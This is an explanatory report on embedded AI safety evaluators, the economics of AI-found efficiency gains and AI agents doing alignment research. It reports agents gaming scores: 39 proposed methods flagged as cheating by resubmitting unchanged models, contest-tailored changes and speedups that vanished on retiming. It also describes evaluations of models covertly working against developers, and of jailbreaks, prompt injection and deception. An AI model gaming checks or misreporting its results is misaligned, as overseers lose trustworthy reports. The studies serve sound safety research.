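METR's assessment began before AI developers made a broader commitment to outside evaluation in September 2026. After several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company and have access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord includes a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices.

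Anthropic first named the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator, and on 15 October announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. It also works with another evaluator, SecureBio. The two main evaluators, METR and Accenture, have different financial ties to Anthropic. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free usage and access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports this alongside an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses.

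OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a defined task:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and a test of its monitoring |
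| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

These are short projects with small teams. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. Depending on the task, assessors can see model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible.

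Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo Research may interview employees whom OpenAI has approved and can suggest others. It can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may say publicly when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how redactions limit its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that these terms fall well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

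Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI answers that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

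In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this. An auditor of an efficiency claim would also depend on employees who felt able to explain, for example, that the company had stopped tuning the old code long before comparing it with the new code.

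None of OpenAI's four assignments covers a kernel, a scheduler or the cost of serving a model. That is a sensible choice for a handful of small organisations, because a model that deceives its developers is more dangerous than an exaggerated speedup. METR's team at Anthropic could probably add the training-code task with little extra work, since they would need only the task, a machine and a clock. Google and Meta, which made five of the seven claims in the table, also signed the White House accord, but the auditors it calls for would examine their safety practices and have no reason to check the 0.7% gain.

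## How large must an organisation be for such gains to pay?

An organisation can work out whether its own search would pay without confirming Google's 0.7%. The same search costs about as much for a laboratory with 50 accelerators as for a company with 100,000, but the saving grows with the amount of computing that uses the result.

### The break-even point

The saving that matters is the percentage cut in the whole computing bill, which can be much smaller than the speedup of one part. Google's tiling rule made a kernel 23% faster but shortened Gemini's training by only 1%, because the kernel took up about 5.3% of training time.

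A search that uses *C* hours of computing and saves a fraction *f* of later computing breaks even after *C*/*f* hours of later computing. For example, suppose a search tests 2,000 candidates for 100 accelerator-hours each, the most that Novikov and colleagues consider feasible. It uses 200,000 hours, so if it saves 1%, it breaks even after 20 million hours of training. At one hour per candidate, it uses 2,000 hours and breaks even after 200,000. Google hasn't published how much computing the tiling search used, but timing a kernel is quick, so it probably used closer to 2,000 hours than 200,000.

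This is how long a 1% saving takes to repay each search, if the organisation's accelerators are always busy with work that benefits:

| Accelerators | 100 hours per candidate | 1 hour per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8 days | 2 hours |
| 1,000 | 2.3 years | 8 days |
| 50 | 46 years | 5.5 months |
| 8 | 285 years | 2.9 years |

A new chip or model design can make a kernel obsolete within a year or two, so in this example the expensive search makes sense only for organisations with several thousand accelerators, while a laboratory with 50 can justify the cheap one.

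Large companies can also afford to look for much smaller gains. A company with 100,000 accelerators needs a saving of only 0.02% to repay the expensive search within a year, while an organisation with 1,000 needs 2.3% and a laboratory with 50 needs 46%.

Small groups usually have less well-tuned code, which leaves more room for improvement. If a laboratory with 50 accelerators can save 20% instead of 1%, the cheap search pays for itself in about eight days. The laboratory may not need to search if somebody else publishes a faster kernel. A thousand laboratories with 50 accelerators each, all using the same open-source library, could together gain as much from an improvement to it as one company with 50,000.

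### A search for under $200

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, tried a very simple search loop called autoresearch on code that trains a small language model. According to VentureBeat, an AI agent gets the training script and a fixed amount of computing for each experiment, typically five minutes on one GPU. It changes the script, trains the model and measures how well the model predicts text. It keeps the change if the result is better and undoes it otherwise. The loop keeps only the current best version of the script, with no database of programs.

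Fortune (2026) reports that the agent found 20 improvements in 700 experiments over two days. Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger but still small model, which then trained 11% faster. *Auto-research*, by the blogger adlrocha, reports that the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. One of the improvements fixed an oversight that skilled people had missed in months of work on the code.

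The original training run cost about $48 on eight H100 GPUs, or roughly $3 per GPU-hour. If each of the 700 experiments took five minutes on one GPU, the search used about 58 GPU-hours, or $175. Each later training run saves about 1.8 GPU-hours, so the search pays for itself after 33 runs. A group with eight GPUs could do those runs in three days. This estimate leaves out the fees for the agent's model and the value of Karpathy's time, but the group still wouldn't have to be large.

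Autoresearch was this cheap because the training script already contained most of an evaluator, and because a five-minute test on a small model was a good enough guide to a larger one. The second condition gets harder to meet as models grow. Karpathy could check his 20 changes with a two-hour run, but a company that trains a very large model can't repeat the whole training run to check each change.

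### What one per cent costs

A stricter experiment by METR (2026) suggests that the 11% also depended on the starting code. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100s. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 successive improvements.

METR first estimated the cost of progress by people. Two of the most active contestants said they had spent about 140 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record, and raised those estimates because they were lower than the contestants' own. It estimated that each 1% saved took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. The figure is very uncertain and excludes GPU costs and the earlier research that some contestants built on. Most of the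 contestants' time went into ideas that failed.

METR then gave six AI models the code from record 78, 32 GPUs, and up to $10,000 each for model fees and computing. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed the programs again. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, nearly as many as Karpathy's agent, but achieved only about a tenth of the gain, probably because the first 78 records, at least one of them AI-generated, already included most of the easy improvements.

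Running experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost in most of these attempts. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful, because the agents had 32 GPUs available all the time and ran more tests than they needed. But it doubts that a cheaper set-up would have produced much larger speedups.

METR calls the budget at which a person would achieve the same improvement as the agent the "expenditure horizon". For Opus 4.8, it was $3,300, and the agent was the better buy only below that budget. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people need only $1,000 for each 1% improvement, the horizon falls to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400.

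The person who maintains the contest would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the other changes were tailored to the contest's exact finishing line, such as one that stopped training part of the network just before the end. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR didn't test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tested agents working alone, so its results are weak evidence of what a person could do with their help.

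METR's $2,500 gives another estimate of the necessary size. A 1% saving is worth that much to anyone who will spend $250,000 on the computing it speeds up, which at $3 per GPU-hour is about ten GPUs running for a year. The contest's own runs would not justify the expense, because each costs about 57 cents and a 1% saving would take around 440,000 of them to recover $2,500. But ideas from the contest can be valuable elsewhere. Muon, a training method that a contestant invented for it, is now widely used.

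The ten-GPU estimate holds only where testing is nearly as cheap as in the contest. According to METR, a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on training to tell whether some changes help its largest models. Hardly anyone except a company that spends $100 million on a training run can justify that expense for a 5% saving.

Some changes, such as a faster way of serving a model, are much cheaper to test, even at a large company. For these, a small group's main cost is probably the time of the person who writes the evaluator. A month of work at $150 an hour costs $24,000, the same as 8,000 GPU-hours at $3, or four times as much as the computing in the cheap search above. A 1% saving would repay that month only after 800,000 GPU-hours, or almost two years on 50 GPUs. A small group should therefore start with code for which it already has a reliable test.

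### Do the gains speed up AI development?

Companies can use the computing they save for research, so a faster kernel could help them develop the next model sooner. The direct effect is small compared with the growth in hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, a 1% cut in training time is equivalent to about three days of growth.

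The 20% cut in serving costs that OpenAI reports is worth more. With such a cut, a company that used half its chips for serving and half for research could move a tenth of all its chips to research. Its research computing would rise by 20%, which is about eight weeks of growth.

These gains would matter much more if they compounded, with each better model finding larger savings that help to train the next one. Kernels offer little room for this. Cunningham and eight other economists point out that a kernel already running at 50% of a chip's peak can at most double in speed. The Trainium kernels that AccelOpt improved reached 61% of peak on average, so they could become at most about 1.6 times faster.

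The kernel's share of training time also limits the savings. After the tiling rule, the Gemini kernel takes up about 4.4% of training time. Speeding it up by a factor of 1.23 a second time would save only 0.8%, and a third such speedup would save less than 0.7%. Even if the kernel took no time, the total saving would be 5.3% of the original training time. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to cause temporary "growth spurts" when it quickly improves one part of AI development and the other parts then limit overall progress.

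*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but can't reach the high ones. The robot clears the low branches quickly, and sending it out again adds little. In METR's contest runs, extra spending also brought smaller and smaller gains. A better model can reach higher branches, so a company's savings may come mostly when it adopts a new model, rather than steadily.

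Kernels aren't the only thing AI can improve, and Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI research as a whole could keep accelerating without additional people or chips. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers to find better algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For their calculation, they assume that:

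- a 1% increase in research effort eventually makes training 1% more efficient
- training that is 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the index

The loop sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive, because 15% of 0.065 is about 0.01, or 1%. The original 1% of research effort then produces another 1%, and so on.

By one rough estimate, each point on the index has made engineers 9% more productive in recent years. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025, when studies found no clear benefit from AI for engineers, and Opus 4.8. Sixteen successive gains of 9% make a roughly fourfold increase, and Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. At 9%, an extra 1% of research effort leads to another 0.6%, then 0.3%, and so on, until the loop dies out at a total of about 2.4%.

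That conclusion depends on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and if the true figure is twofold, the 9% falls to about 4%. But they also assume that training becomes three times as efficient each year, while another estimate they list is ten times a year for the whole process of developing a model. Using that estimate, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so 9% would be enough.

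Each extra point also seems to help researchers more than it used to, so the 9% figure is probably rising. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the nine economists call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The calculation also leaves out the extra revenue that better or cheaper models bring in, which pays for more chips to train better models. Savings in serving would probably contribute most through this slower route, because they make each answer cheaper without making the model better at research.

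This summer, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, that the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. It also judged that Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI. METR later estimated that progress at the company had become almost twice as fast. That estimate covers every way AI helps Anthropic's researchers, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of faster kernels or cheaper serving.

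The case for expecting much more rests on how quickly the models have improved. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that in four years they went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues report that his co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Such a model could go beyond tuning kernels and look for new designs and training methods, where the possible gains are much larger. For example, contestants have made training 33 times as fast since the speedrun began, while a kernel at 50% of peak can become at most twice as fast.

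The median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to an OpenAI chart in Willison (2026). That is the price of four hours of work at METR's rate of $150 an hour. Willison guesses that the sharp rise from late July came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

Such spending shows that OpenAI finds the agents useful, but not how much they speed up its research. To estimate that, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide their research budgets among people, experiments and AI agents, how quickly their algorithms are improving, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

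## Can safety researchers outside the companies get the same help from AI?

Companies use AI agents mainly to make their models more capable and cheaper to run. AI safety researchers study how AI systems go wrong and how to prevent it, and many work at universities, charities and government institutes that have no large computing cluster. How much agents can help them depends first on the task. The search loops at Google and Meta had an automatic score, a working program to start from, and tests that could be repeated many times. Some safety research has all three, but much of it has no automatic score.

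### A score and an argument

A model is sycophantic if it gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees. A researcher can measure this by asking a model a few hundred questions, telling it that its correct answers are wrong, and counting how often it changes them. The count for the model as downloaded is the baseline. One attempt to train sycophancy out of a small open model takes about half an hour on a single GPU, so a few agents can make a hundred attempts in two days.

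Suppose a company argues that its new model is safe because it never deceived anyone during testing. A reviewer has to decide whether the tests covered the situations that matter, and whether a model that recognised the tests would behave the same way elsewhere. No program can score the reviewer's judgement. Experts may disagree about the company's argument, and it may take years to find out who was right.

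In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect agents that do this kind of work to make systematic errors that nobody detects. One reason is that the errors left after review will be the ones reviewers are worst at catching. If an agent writes 100 arguments and a reviewer throws out the 80 with visible flaws, the reviewer has missed any flaws in the other 20. Impossible speed exposed one of the faulty softmax kernels, but there is no physical limit to check an argument against. They also expect agents with the same training to make similar mistakes, so a second agent's approval is weaker evidence than a second person's.

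### Training away ten failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents on the measurable kind of problem. They chose ten failures and, for each one, an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters that showed it:

- sycophancy
- jailbreaks, where the model helps with a harmful request because of a trick in the wording
- prompt injection, where it obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output
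- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, here meaning claims that a given source doesn't support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, where it exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short description of it. A separate copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions or on a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the target model, an evaluator scored the result, and the agent posted it to a forum that the others could read.

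The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. If a model scores 0.4 on a benchmark before training and 0.7 after, the method has closed half of the gap to a perfect score of 1. Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combine the results with a geometric mean, so a very poor result on one benchmark greatly lowers the score. If a method closes 60%, 50% and 2% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 37% but the geometric mean is 18%.

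For each failure, the best method also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap, but the best one for sycophancy closed only 26%.

As with kernels, the agents' gains from optimizing for a narrow test mostly didn't carry over to other tests. When Chen and colleagues scored a prompt-injection search on a single benchmark, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2% on another benchmark for the same failure, and did worse than no training on a third. Of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed in all, a monitoring system flagged 39 as cheating. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

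Scores on a test of following instructions also fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for half of them. In its summary of the study, Anthropic nonetheless says that the fixes improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities". Each method passed the capability check because the check used 200 prompts and could detect only a drop of about 11 to 13 points or more. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that the abilities are unchanged.

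### Thirty ideas from 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety to propose training methods. The participants submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The comparison was very uneven. The people wrote down methods for Chen and colleagues to run and never saw the results, whereas the agents could learn from every score. The agents also had about 150 methods scored per failure, compared with about four human ideas. If the two sides' ideas had been equally good, the agents would have had the best one about 97% of the time on each failure, and on all seven about 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison either.

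On deception, the researchers' best idea was much the same as the agents'. Both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%, so much of the difference probably came from refining the idea. Human ideas didn't help the agents, which did about as well in 30 searches that started from a researcher's proposal as in 30 where they chose their own direction.

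This suggests that outside researchers could hand over the slow work of testing variants to agents. It is weaker evidence on whether agents could replace them, because people chose the failures, built the scoring and inspected every benchmark by hand. Chen and colleagues titled their blog post on the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the result better.

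### What the searches cost, and what is public

Each agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five for 48 hours costs about $960. Five H200 GPUs for the same time would cost about the same, assuming $4 an hour each. A complete search for one failure therefore costs around $1,900, not counting the models that grade some of the answers. One human idea could cost up to $1,200 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid.

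They also ran two larger kinds of search, which trained a model against all ten failures at once:

| Search | Model the agents trained | Estimated cost | Can outsiders get the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure at a time | Open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters | $1,900 per failure | Yes |
| Ten safety problems at once | Open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters | $56,000 per model | Yes |
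| Ten failures in a company's own model | An early version of Claude Opus 4.8 | Unknown | No |

The $56,000 estimate is based on twelve agents running for a week, each with eight H100s at $3 per GPU-hour. Few university groups have 96 H100s, but a grant could plausibly cover that cost.

In the last of these searches, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its safety training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it raised the model's safety score to 65%, using about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's safety training, scored 72%. The 65% is probably slightly too high, because it is the best of many attempts on the same test that guided the search, and the test covered only the ten failures. Still, of these results, it bears most directly on how companies build models, and it is the only one that researchers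 outside the companies can't rerun.

Chen and colleagues published their code and benchmarks. But an outsider who wants to repeat the smaller searches would need to replace the hidden benchmarks, because the paper names them and the agents can search the web.

Anthropic had published two related studies earlier in 2026. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) came with public code for an agent that fine-tunes a model to reduce sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), agents tried to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

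The score is the share of the gap between the teacher and the strong model's full ability that training recovers. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the strong model could get 80%, and it reaches 75% after training, the score is 0.75. The Decoder reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each had their own workspace, a deliberately vague starting direction, a shared forum and a server that scored their results. They outperformed human researchers, but the gains reportedly vanished in production. Wen and colleagues published the code, so outsiders can work on the problem, but they can't run the production test that the method failed.

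### When the original authors grade the answer

In both Anthropic studies, the agents had a numerical score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions that had no such score. The questions were the central ones from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but weren't yet public. An agent had to answer each question and write its own paper, and the original authors graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

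An agent running on Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 in model fees, GPU time and full web access for each of two questions. One, from a team that included researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was whether a language model's personality can be split into traits that researchers can measure and adjust separately. The other was how to detect that a model for tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed.

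The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. The graders thought the agents' first ideas were sensible and similar to their own initial ideas. But they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents gave up on good ideas too early. The one working on tables ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours, mostly with small artificial tests, even though it had about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the requested kind could work. One of the graders, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

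A second AI agent reviewed each agent's drafts and never recommended accepting them. An outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight. They responded to the criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying something new. Each left more than half of its $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had faked or hidden results.

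One of the tests was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, to see whether better tools would help. That agent found a more realistic dataset, but it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. Its paper had many of the same faults.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had spent months on their own answers, knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. But the agents' own reviewers agreed with most of the graders' criticisms, so bias is unlikely to explain the rejections. The stronger reason for caution is that agents are improving quickly. Before the test, 9 of 11 colleagues who answered a survey wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in engineering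 errors.

### Does it matter who owns the cluster?

There is a good case that outsiders fall behind even when they rent the same model the companies use. The most worrying failures may appear only in the most capable systems, perhaps only after those systems have worked as agents for days, and outsiders can't train such systems. Chen and colleagues expect such failures to need many long, expensive runs. Outsiders also can't find out whether a fix still works in a company's own model. If a university group had found the April method, it could not have discovered that the gains disappear in production. A company can test its fixes on each new model while there is still time to change the model.

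The counterargument is that most safety work doesn't need a private cluster. A search for one failure costs less than a good laptop, the code is public, and several open search loops exist for other kinds of problem. Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed with money left over, so a bigger budget probably wouldn't have made their papers succeed. Companies also struggle with questions that no program can score, although they can ask more experts to judge the answers.

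The evidence favours the view that outside researchers can get the same help from AI in fixing known failures that a benchmark can measure. They can already repeat most of what Chen and colleagues did, and the largest model in that team's public experiments had 72 billion parameters. But the only evidence on whether such fixes also help a company's strongest models is one promising experiment and one reported failure, both from Anthropic.

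### Routes to access

Outside researchers can get at the missing resources in several ways:

| Route | What it supplies | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Renting a model | The agent that does the work | The weights, and some abilities of the newest models |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Training on someone else's chips | Control over parts of the training |
| Compute grants | Chips, or the money to rent them | Company models, and staff to run the experiments |
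| Placement inside a company | Private models and colleagues who know them | Openness, since others may not be able to repeat the work |
| Released environments | The evaluator, the rules and the starting code | Chips, model fees and tests that stay secret |

Outsiders who rent a model usually, but not always, get the same agent that the company's staff use. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it secretly made the model less effective at some AI research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Hidden limits are especially bad for research because a scientist who gets a weak result can't tell whether the model is incapable or has been limited. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the dispute, points out that Anthropic was targeting the development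 of frontier language models, not AI research in general.

Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible, but kept it. In a statement Willison quotes, the company says that Opus 4.8 now answers the requests that Fable 5's safeguards flag, and that the user is told each time. Anthropic's help pages list distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design and kernel development among the blocked tasks. Companies report their infrastructure gains in these kinds of work, so outsiders trying to match those gains get help from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. The limit may affect safety researchers less, since Chen and colleagues' agents ran on Opus 4.8. But Kirgis and colleagues say it kept them from testing Anthropic's strongest model. Anthropic says a less restricted version, Mythos 5, went only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity.

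With hosted fine-tuning, a researcher sends instructions or data to a service, which trains a model on its own chips. The simplest services accept a file of example answers and teach the model to imitate them. One of Chen and colleagues' side experiments gives an idea of how much that restriction costs. They repeated the sycophancy search while limiting what the agents could change:

| What the agents could use | Share of the gap closed |
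|---|---|
| Imitation of examples from public datasets | 6.0% |
| Imitation of any examples, including ones they made | 4.5% |
| The same, plus matching a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

In the third row, the agents could also train the model towards the probabilities given by an unchanged copy of itself, for example when the copy sees the question without the user's objection. In the last row, most methods also changed the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A service that accepts only examples would therefore have ruled out most of the gain, though each row is a single search on one failure and one small model, so the exact gaps may be partly luck. Tinker, a more flexible service that Thinking Machines Lab launched in 2025, lets users define their own training objective. Anyone working with a model that small can also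 rent a GPU and run the training directly.

Compute grants matter more for larger models. Government programmes such as the NAIRR pilot in the United States and the AI Research Resource in Britain give researchers time on large computers. Private funders can pay the remaining costs. Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences funded Kirgis and colleagues, and OpenAI supplied the credits for testing GPT-5.6 Sol. But researchers can't use a grant to buy access to an unreleased model.

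Outside safety researchers can get the same help through a placement at an AI company. All three of Anthropic's studies came at least partly from the Anthropic Fellows Program, which brings in researchers to work on safety projects. This is probably how an early version of Opus 4.8 became available for the August study. Embedded evaluators get similar access, but they check the company's claims instead of pursuing their own research. Places are limited, and the company decides who gets them. Results that depend on a private model are also hard for outsiders to verify, so they have to take a fellow's findings about frontier models on trust.

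Released environments reach the most people. A student with one GPU and a rented model can start from Chen and colleagues' benchmarks and rules instead of spending months building them. But environments become outdated. Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks need new questions as models improve, and they had to check each benchmark manually before using it. A company would help outsiders more by continuing to release new environments than by releasing them once, and it wouldn't have to reveal anything about its own training code.
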